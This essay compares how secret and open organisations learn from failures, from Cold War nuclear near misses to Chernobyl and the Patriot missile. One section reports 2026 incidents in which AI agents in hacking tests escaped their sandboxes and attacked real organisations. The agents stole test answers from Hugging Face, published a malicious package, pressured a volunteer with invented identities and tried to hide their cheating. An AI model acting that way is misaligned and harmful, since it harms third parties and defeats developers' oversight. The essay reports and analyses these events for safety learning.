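### False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert within minutes. By then fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard.

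On 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber command's headquarters and the Pentagon showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The false warning recurred three days later, while engineers were looking for the fault. They traced it to a failed 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly checked its communication lines by sending test messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

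The press reported both episodes within days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the first. Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, reviewed the alarms and reported in October 1980 that 147 false alarms in 18 months had been serious enough for officers to confer about a possible attack. Newspaper readers could not have known there were so many. The senators also concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged that the machines were wrong. That conclusion was reasonable, but people also use the same reasoning to justify tolerating near misses.

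NORAD built a separate centre for testing so that nobody would need to run test data on the live computers. It also changed the messages on its communication lines and added error checks. It might well have made these changes even if the incidents had stayed secret. Publicity also led to the senators' count, congressional hearings and a 1981 audit in which the GAO criticised the age of the computers and the Air Force's plans for replacing them.

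The results were mixed. Publicity about the November 1979 failure didn't prevent the alarms of June 1980. The immediate causes differed, but in both cases test material looked like an attack, and someone studying the first failure carefully might have asked where else that could happen. In 1989 the GAO was still reporting problems with the modernisation of NORAD's computers.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. Officials could not hide the crash, but they assured the public that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

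In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote a secret memo about one of the hydrogen bombs from the 1961 bomber crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina. He reported that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed to stop the arming sequence, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Jones was commenting on a 1962 book by the physicist Ralph Lapp, which gave the wrong number of devices but was right about the main point. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a Freedom of Information Act request, and the Guardian published it in 2013, 52 years after the crash.

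Sandia's engineers did much to make bombs safer before details of the Goldsboro near miss were published. They added sensors to detect whether a bomb had moved as it would in a real attack. In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a weapon would explode in an accident. During the 1970s Sandia developed a design whose arming circuits fail safely in a crash or fire, and the first bombs to use it entered service in 1977. Two later bomber crashes, in Spain and Greenland, also spurred this work, so it can't all be attributed to Goldsboro.

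But the engineers also spent years urging the armed forces to refit or retire older weapons, and some of those were still on alert bombers in the 1980s. Outsiders couldn't help because they didn't know how close a 3.8-megaton bomb had come to exploding in North Carolina. Residents and members of Congress also lacked the best argument against routinely flying armed bombers over American towns, which continued until 1968. When Congress and the press learned in 1990 about the risks of one older weapon, a short-range missile, the defense secretary took it off alert bombers within weeks.

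### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials apparently feared it was cover for a real attack, and the Soviet military put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, advised against responding in kind. In 1989, as he was leaving government, he complained that intelligence agencies had not taken the episode seriously enough.

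The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then reviewed the evidence and concluded in February 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and criticised analysts who had confidently dismissed the Soviet fears in 1984. The National Security Archive, a private research group, tried for more than a decade to get the review. It came out in October 2015, on the orders of the interagency panel that hears classification appeals.

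Some correction happened much earlier. British officials proposed in 1984 that NATO tell Moscow more about its nuclear exercises. President Reagan took Soviet fear more seriously after 1983, though historians disagree about how much this episode contributed. It is hard to tell from the public record whether the intelligence agencies fixed the analytical faults the board described.

Outsiders knew of the war scare by about 1990, mainly through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain. They didn't know that a presidential board had found the fear plausible and the analysis poor, so they couldn't ask how the agencies had responded. The board may have overestimated the danger, as some historians argue, but those historians could have made their case 25 years sooner if they had been able to read the board's evidence.

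The NORAD, Goldsboro and Able Archer cases are too different to show how much publication matters. An error on a warning screen is easier to find and fix than a superpower's misreading of an exercise. NORAD's alarms also became public partly because aircraft took off and many people saw the screens. Secrecy about Goldsboro and Able Archer didn't stop insiders from learning, but it left them to argue alone with colleagues who had other priorities.

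### The break-ins of 2026

The AI failures of 2026 allow a closer comparison, because several organisations had similar accidents within months of each other and disclosed them at different speeds. AI developers test how well a model can hack by asking it to break into practice systems. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some safeguards turned off. In several such tests, models reached the internet and attacked real organisations.

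| Who ran or commissioned the test | Break-ins or attempts | When it knew | When the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Own statement, after the victim's |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Own statement |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Own statement |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Press report, then a short statement |
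| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September | Own statement |
| Google | May | Late July, according to its tester | 18 September | Press report, then confirmation |

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, became the first to disclose that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed what the attacker had reached and what staff had repaired, although the company didn't yet know whose model it was. The disclosure also advised other defenders to have a model ready to run on their own machines, because the safeguards on commercial AI models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and had blocked analysis of the attack.

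Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. They had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later disclosed the near misses. By OpenAI's account, agents had begun in May to leave each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got out again. The managers in charge of incident response had not understood the significance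 of the notes.

OpenAI had two months of warnings and learned too little from them, even though classification was not an obstacle. It conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

#### From one company to the next

The admission prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July, and it found three break-ins the next day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its prompts had told the model, Claude, that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most elaborate case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

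OpenAI's failure was a warning sign for Anthropic, and it took three days to expose a fault that had been there for months.

Irregular also worked for Meta and Google. Citing anonymous sources, Mann reported a break-in by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta then confirmed an incident in a brief statement. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular called it the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective.

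Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into three companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it had told all the relevant labs in late July, about seven weeks earlier. Google had contacted the victims, and Irregular had fixed its environment, so the delay probably did little direct harm. But it deprived other testing companies of another example of a fictional target sharing a real company's name, which had also happened in one of Anthropic's tests.

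*Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case the institute found itself. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm, so this was mostly a near miss. AISI contained the incident within an hour of discovering it and published its account a week later.

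#### What readers of all the reports could learn

Several of the reports describe the same contributing cause, a task that had, or seemed to have, no permitted solution. OpenAI blamed its incident partly on test tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. AISI found that a faulty prompt had sometimes led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. An engineer who read only one of these reports might have taken the impossible task for a local mistake. Together, the reports suggest that any tester should check that a task is solvable before giving it to a capable agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to do this.

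Early explanations can be wrong, and publishing them lets outsiders see the correction too. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. It revised this explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also released the transcript of the package case.

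Anthropic's staff found a fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for outside scrutiny by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The first search had missed the set of transcripts that revealed it. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

OpenAI responded by removing the package server from its research environment, cutting off most outgoing connections and stopping all work on the model mainly responsible. AISI tightened its control of internet access. Anthropic paused its hacking tests, installed a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and built new tests, including one inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. In a simulation of Anthropic's own worst case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. This is an improvement, but the problem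 remains, and the newer models always said, correctly, that they were in a simulation before they took such actions.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the oldest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company also committed to publishing simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with longer for complex cases involving other organisations. Staff who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders, though OpenAI can drop any of these commitments at any time.

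### What the law required and what Washington did

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to tell the public about the break-in at Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the incident laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define an incident the same way. Nobody had been hurt, so only the clause on models that deceive their developer could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every part of it. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary, and it would have gone to state officials.

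They also pointed out that such laws require facts nobody has at the start. OpenAI's technical report later provided one such fact when it disclosed that some models had tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide their cheating. This strengthens the case that the models deceived their developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena had also asked whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. The report answered that question in its account of May and June.

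Congress could question Meta about the break-in because it had been made public. Two days after Meta's statement, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, sent the company 18 questions, many with several parts. In the letter, published by Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026), she asked for a time-stamped account of the incident, complete transcripts, the names of any federal agencies Meta had told, and any earlier cases it had not disclosed.

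On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The breach helped to promote the bill but can't have inspired it, because the draft was dated 13 July (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The reporting duty also applied only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so the bill as drafted would not have required a report of the breach.

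Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three broader bills were under consideration in early December.

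The White House moved faster, after first meeting companies in August about a review framework it kept private. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website because the practice version of the form hadn't loaded. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Hashim and colleagues reported that in December the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

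Michael's process could help or hinder outside correction. Under it, companies may send the government reports that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But if the Pentagon classifies what it receives, a company might no longer be able to publish an account like Anthropic's.

### The same tests in a classified program

If an intelligence agency had run OpenAI's tests inside a classified program, its network would probably have had no internet connection, which would have prevented the break-in unless someone made a mistake like Irregular's. If the agents had got out anyway, Hugging Face would still have caught them and could have published its 16 July post, because a victim without a clearance has no duty to keep the secret.

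Much of what followed depended on OpenAI's admission. Hugging Face wrote in its post that an AI agent had attacked a company, which sounded like the work of criminals. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, it did so only as a customer worried about its data. The two companies later matched stolen credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's records. An agency could have used a server that was harder to trace, or asked Hugging Face to keep quiet about the attack. OpenAI also reported the flaw in the package server to the server's developer, whereas an agency could have kept it secret for use in its own operations.

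Without the admission, Anthropic would have had much less reason to search its records that week, and Irregular might have gone on running tests with an open connection. AISI would have found its own incident anyway, because its security team noticed the traffic. AISI is a government body that tests dangerous capabilities, and it published within a week, so a state can disclose this kind of failure if it wants to.

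The chain of discoveries may have depended on unusual luck. Several companies shared one contractor, and after July reporters were looking for this kind of story. Someone might also have caught the open connection later in a routine check. Until then, the companies that Claude had broken into would probably not have known about the break-ins.

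## Do secret programs learn from their own failures, and do the lessons reach others?

Secrecy need not stop insiders from fixing a fault. Sandia's engineers, for example, made bombs safer after the Goldsboro crash, and an agency that hid a break-in like OpenAI's from the public could still repair its own test network. But the lesson may not reach others with the same problem. Classification is the obvious explanation when it doesn't, but rivals may also refuse to share, people may fear blame, or nobody may bother to pass the lesson on. One way to tell whether classification was the cause is to ask whether the lesson would have reached them if the classification markings had been removed and nothing else had changed.

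### Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument that secret organisations learn badly. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified records of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces to compare two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will inevitably have serious accidents, because their faults combine in ways nobody predicts and spread before anyone can intervene. The high-reliability theorists, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They had found organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. The leaders of these organisations put safety first, kept backups for people and equipment, trained junior staff to act on their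 own judgement, and learned from mistakes.

Sagan thought the nuclear record fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because people had learned so little from their mistakes. The cause of an accident is often unclear, so officials can choose the explanation that suits them. Junior staff hide errors that their superiors would punish. Secrecy makes both problems worse by keeping units from hearing about each other's accidents and outsiders from challenging the official explanation.

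One of his cases is a false alarm from the end of the Cuban missile crisis. On the morning of 28 October 1962, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Nothing exploded. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they had confused the two. Seventeen years later, test data on NORAD's screens again looked like an attack. Whatever NORAD's staff changed after Moorestown didn't prevent the second alarm, even though the same command had handled both and needed nobody's permission to learn from the first. Outsiders couldn't push for a fix because they didn't hear about Moorestown for decades.

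La Porte objected in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that Sagan had made the Berkeley group sound more optimistic than it was. The group had studied a few organisations with unusually good records, such as Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, to find out how they managed it, and had never promised that others could do the same. These researchers like to tell the story of a sailor who lost a tool on a carrier's flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. He reported it, the ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony on deck.

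The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain the same facts. No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. High-reliability theorists can attribute this to the safeguards, while Sagan can point to the near misses and attribute it to luck. The Berkeley group also chose its organisations for their good records, so its studies can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway.

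The two sides disagree less about secrecy than they seem to. An aircraft carrier has many secrets and its crew still learns, so secrecy doesn't rule out internal learning. But La Porte also held that reliable organisations usually have knowledgeable outsiders watching them, such as regulators, who make sure managers face consequences for neglecting safety. Classification removes most of these outsiders.

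### The Thresher and the submarine safety program

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial off New England, and all 129 people on board died. A naval court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably burst. Spray from the leak then probably shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up. (Some later analysts, working from underwater sound recordings, think an electrical failure came first.)

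People in the Navy already knew that such joints could fail. One had given way in 1960 on another submarine, the Barbel, and let in about 18 tons of water before the crew could surface. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints and found 14 percent below standard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with about 400 substandard joints. The yard had tested only as many as it could without delaying the ship. Secrecy didn't keep any of this from the people who could have acted on it, but they gave the schedule priority.

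That December the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program. It covers the parts that keep the sea out and the parts that let a flooded submarine surface. For each part, the Navy must have written proof that workers used the right material and that the finished work passed its tests. Without the proof, it doesn't certify the submarine to dive to its full depth. A program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can't waive a technical requirement. Only a separate engineering authority can do that, and a third group audits the other two.

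Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified; the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, lacked full certification. This comparison overstates the program's effect a little, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. From the end of the Second World War through the loss of the Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines, one of them in a collision, or about one every six years. Even at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Better training and equipment probably explain some of the improvement, but going so long without a loss is strong evidence that the Navy learned something. When the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005, one sailor died, but the hull held and the crew got it to the surface.

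Documents are limited as proof because they can be falsified. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted that over three decades she had falsified strength test results for more than 240 batches of steel for Navy submarines. The Navy's auditors had the documents they required, but those documents contained the false results.

The Navy did most of this learning while its inquiry stayed secret. It began releasing the full records only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain, James Bryant, sued for them. But the public knew that the Thresher had sunk, and a congressional committee held hearings and published much of the testimony, so the program had outside watchers of the kind La Porte described. The Soviet and Russian navies were at least as secretive and lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea after 1963, so secrecy alone doesn't determine whether a navy learns.

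### From submarines to the space shuttle

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA is a civilian agency and its engineers could discuss foam freely, so almost anyone there could have learned from these near misses.

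The investigation board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, looked for organisations that managed similar risks better, and held up SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear reactor program as models. It particularly admired how they separated the people who have to meet a schedule from the people who decide whether something is safe, and recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with sole power to waive technical requirements. Navy staff were also studying NASA's 1986 Challenger disaster more systematically than NASA was. The board noted that the reactor program had taught the lessons of that accident to more than 5,000 of its own people since 1996.

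NASA set up an independent technical authority, although it later changed the arrangement. Shuttles flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. The new structure alone didn't solve the foam problem, and a large piece came off on the first of those flights.

This lesson could pass from a secretive program to a civilian one because NASA needed only the unclassified part. The Navy classifies a submarine's maximum depth, but not its rules on who may overrule an engineer. It also helped that a retired admiral led the board, and that NASA and the Navy had begun comparing their safety methods in 2002, before the accident. But NASA was borrowing a way of organising work, and did so about 40 years after the Navy adopted it. A warning about a particular fault has to arrive much faster and with more technical detail.

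### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a water-cooled type with two dangerous features. First, the nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam, because water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Second, the control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction, had graphite sections hanging beneath them. When a rod was lowered from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, which sped up the reaction there. If too few rods were already in the core, an emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power for several seconds.

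Engineers had seen both problems before the Chernobyl disaster. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The two warnings failed to prevent the disaster for different reasons.

#### Leningrad, 1975

Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the first of these events, mostly from memoirs. On the night of 30 November 1975, an operator at Leningrad disconnected the wrong turbine generator and the reactor shut down. A by-product that absorbs neutrons then built up in the core. The staff were under pressure to produce electricity, and by one engineer's account they also feared losing their bonuses. They broke the operating rules and pulled out nearly all the control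 rods to restart quickly. Only one region of the core restarted. It overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material spread over the surrounding area.

The ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while the Energy Ministry was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Chernobyl and Kursk. According to Yusov and colleagues, the weapons ministry kept the Energy Ministry's staff out of the investigation into the accident at Leningrad and refused to show them its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the control room the day after the accident and asked to read the log. He couldn't, because the plant's director had forbidden his staff to share such information with Energy Ministry employees. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. Yet the following year a commission of the weapons ministry was discussing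 a faster emergency shutdown system, which suggests that it saw a problem beyond one defective channel.

The Leningrad accident did lead to a new operating rule at Chernobyl, which required staff to shut down a reactor if its core held fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test on the night of the Chernobyl disaster, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at his plant and others thought the limit was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. Dyatlov had good reason to blame the designers, since a Soviet court had sent him to prison, but the IAEA advisers also concluded that the operators didn't know why the limit mattered for safety. During the test they went well below it, probably without knowing by how much. The weapons ministry had passed on the rule without explaining the reason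 for it, and people tend to follow rules less strictly when they misunderstand their purpose.

Secrecy and rivalry both kept the lesson of the Leningrad accident from spreading, and rivalry seems to have mattered more. Even a strict security officer could have admitted the engineers who were about to run the same reactor, because few people had a greater need to know about the accident. The director aimed his ban at a competing ministry, and secrecy gave him an easy way to enforce it. This judgement depends heavily on memoirs, including Borets's, because the investigators' findings are still unpublished.

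#### Ignalina, 1983

Secrecy explains much less about the second warning. In late 1983, engineers starting up the first reactor at Ignalina measured the effect of the control rods' graphite. Others saw it in the same weeks at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The chief design engineer told every plant with an RBMK that he would restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but according to the IAEA advisers, "apparently the matter was forgotten".

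Several people had understood the danger. The reactor's scientific manager warned in writing that an emergency shutdown might speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The startup teams proposed a new rod design and, until it was ready, a limit on the number of withdrawn rods. The designers had known of possible remedies for years, including one the chief design engineer had proposed in February 1977. But many people apparently thought the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur. The rods still took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and engineers installed a system that took 2.5 seconds only after the disaster.

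Declassifying these letters in 1984 would probably not have changed how the plants responded, because they received the warning anyway and ignored it. The main obstacle was neglect, reinforced by the cost of stopping reactors to refit them. Secrecy did matter at lower levels, because a manager can more easily set aside a letter that operators and the public never hear about. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983), a secret KGB note written in May, called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous Soviet nuclear plants. Samoilov was concerned about their lack of a protective shell, not the rods, and an operator at Chernobyl would have had no chance to read the note.

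After the explosion, blame also became an obstacle to learning. A Soviet commission, whose findings the National Security Archive has published, blamed mainly the operators. It also criticised the Energy Ministry for failing to learn from earlier accidents, but didn't mention that the weapons ministry had withheld the evidence about Leningrad from that ministry. Soviet experts gave foreign specialists a similar account in Vienna that August and left out the fault in the rods. Western analysts then couldn't reproduce the explosion in computer models without an additional cause, and several suggested the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. The IAEA's advisers, who had found the original account plausible, published their correction in 1992.

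### The Patriot's clock

The Patriot air-defence system also had a fault that people knew about before it killed anyone. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area didn't fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes this to the software in the battery's control computer, which had been running for more than 100 hours.

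The computer counted time in tenths of a second. Binary arithmetic can't represent one tenth exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal, so the computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each count. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second. By then the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, and a Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar looked for the missile in the wrong place, found nothing there and treated the first detection as a false alarm. (Programmers had corrected the conversion in some parts of the software but not others. If they had left it equally wrong everywhere, most of the error would have cancelled out.)

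Israeli crews found the problem first, and two weeks before the attack, according to GAO, they gave the US Army data showing that a Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. They had recorded how their batteries performed, which American commanders had declined to do. The Army corrected the software within days. On 21 February it also warned Patriot users about "very long run times", according to a passage Hefley quoted from the GAO report. The Army didn't specify how long was too long, and officials assumed that nobody ran a battery continuously for more than eight hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

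The lesson passed from one country's armed forces to another's in wartime, despite classification, but the American army did not pass it on clearly to its crew at Dhahran. The crew could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took a minute or two. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been enough, and it would have told an eavesdropper very little. The crew would have received the same vague message even with no secrecy at all. Careless assumptions blocked the lesson, and the slow delivery of software in a war zone also contributed to the failure.

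A correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. If Postol and Lewis were right that Patriots destroyed few or no Scud warheads in that war, the battery could easily have fired and missed, but it would at least have had a chance to stop the missile. A year later the GAO published the whole story in an unclassified report, and programming teachers have used it as an example of a rounding error ever since.

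### The messages in Al Jazeera's broadcasts

Secrecy was much more to blame in the case of Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Nevada whose company, eTreppid, began to interest American intelligence officials in 2002. According to *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim*, a New York Times report from February 2011 copied to the Infowarrior mailing list, Montgomery said that Al Jazeera was broadcasting hidden messages to terrorists and that his software could decode them. A former CIA official told the Times that for a few months the agency regarded the software as its "most important, most sensitive" intelligence tool. The company soon won almost $10 million in contracts from the military's Special Operations Command.

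In December 2003 the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, warned that attacks on the scale of 11 September might be near. Airlines cancelled flights from Europe over the holidays, and the White House considered ordering the military to shoot down an airliner over the Atlantic. PBS reports that few of the officials who acted on the warning knew exactly where it came from, because agencies kept their sources in separate compartments.

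French officials, whose flights were among those grounded, demanded to see the software. Their engineers concluded that the claims were a hoax because broadcast images had too few pixels to contain the supposed messages. The CIA also came to believe in 2003 that the technology was fake, but the Times reported that the agency apparently never told Special Operations Command. Former officials said the CIA didn't investigate how the mistake had happened or hold anyone responsible. Techdirt's *US Paid Millions For Bogus (Patented) Intelligence Software* points out that the government kept buying from Montgomery for years afterwards. In 2009 the Air Force gave his next company a contract worth about $3 million.

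By then, former colleagues of Montgomery had also told the FBI that he had rigged demonstrations for military visitors. He has denied any fraud, and no court has convicted him of fraud over the software. In 2016, a federal judge dismissed his libel suit against James Risen, one of the two reporters on the Times story, after Montgomery failed to produce the software.

The public learned of the episode in December 2009. That month Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009) featured Aram Roston, the journalist who had uncovered it for Playboy. Montgomery and his former business partner had been suing each other since 2006, and a trial could have exposed the episode sooner, but the Justice Department invoked the state secrets privilege to keep details of the software out of court. National Security Law Brief's *Contracted National Security Software may be a "complete fraud* (2011)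 mentions the suspicion that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. That suspicion is reasonable, though the lawsuits also involved real contracts with secret programs, and an outsider can't tell how much of the material deserved protection.

In this case, removing the classification would have changed almost everything. Al Jazeera's broadcasts were public, and anyone with a recording could have counted the pixels, but the claim about them was secret. If the government had announced the claim, engineers would probably have disproved it within days. Sharing the CIA's opinion with more cleared readers might also have been enough, because a contracting officer who knew of it would have been unlikely to sign the later contracts. Fear of blame helped limit who knew, since officials who had taken the software to the White House had little reason to write a frank account of it for colleagues at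 other agencies. The intelligence agencies never corrected their own procedures in any way that outsiders can see, so both internal learning and outside correction seem to have failed.

### Lessons that stay put without secrecy

Two recent GAO audits suggest that lessons often fail to reach others even when they aren't secret, so classification may not be the reason a secret program's lesson didn't spread.

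#### The Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use versions that share the same basic airframe and hundreds of parts. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports that in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the Marine Corps and Air Force had serious accidents at rates 36 to 88 percent above their averages for the previous eight years.

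The three services share an office that manages the aircraft, but they didn't routinely tell each other's crews about hazards and accidents. From 2020 to 2025 they held no joint meeting on emergency procedures. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) quotes a Marine officer who told the auditors that crews had to rely on "underground" information.

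In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people on board. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that accident investigators found the joint office had earlier assessed the risk of failures in the gearbox that drives the rotors but hadn't communicated the findings. The services therefore had less opportunity to change their training and guidance. Sharing the findings might not have saved the crew, who might have flown the same mission anyway. But the case closely resembles the invented example, in which the shipping analysts use the same model as the targeting staff and never hear about its error.

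The auditors blame poor communication, unclear responsibility, difficult engineering and shifting budgets, and list no obstacle related to classification. Defense One reported that the Navy's own review also found that the services have different missions, priorities and tolerance for risk, and that a full fix for the gearbox will take until 2034. These problems reflect partly a mild rivalry among three organisations that each look after their own fleet, but mostly neglect. Half of the 28 serious or medium risks that the joint office had yet to resolve in June 2025 had been unresolved for about nine years or more. The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but as of July 2026 GAO still listed every one as open.

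#### Buying AI

Some of the same habits appear in the government's purchases of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies: the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Officials at all four said they did not systematically collect lessons because no policy required them to. The auditors checked the policies and found that none did.

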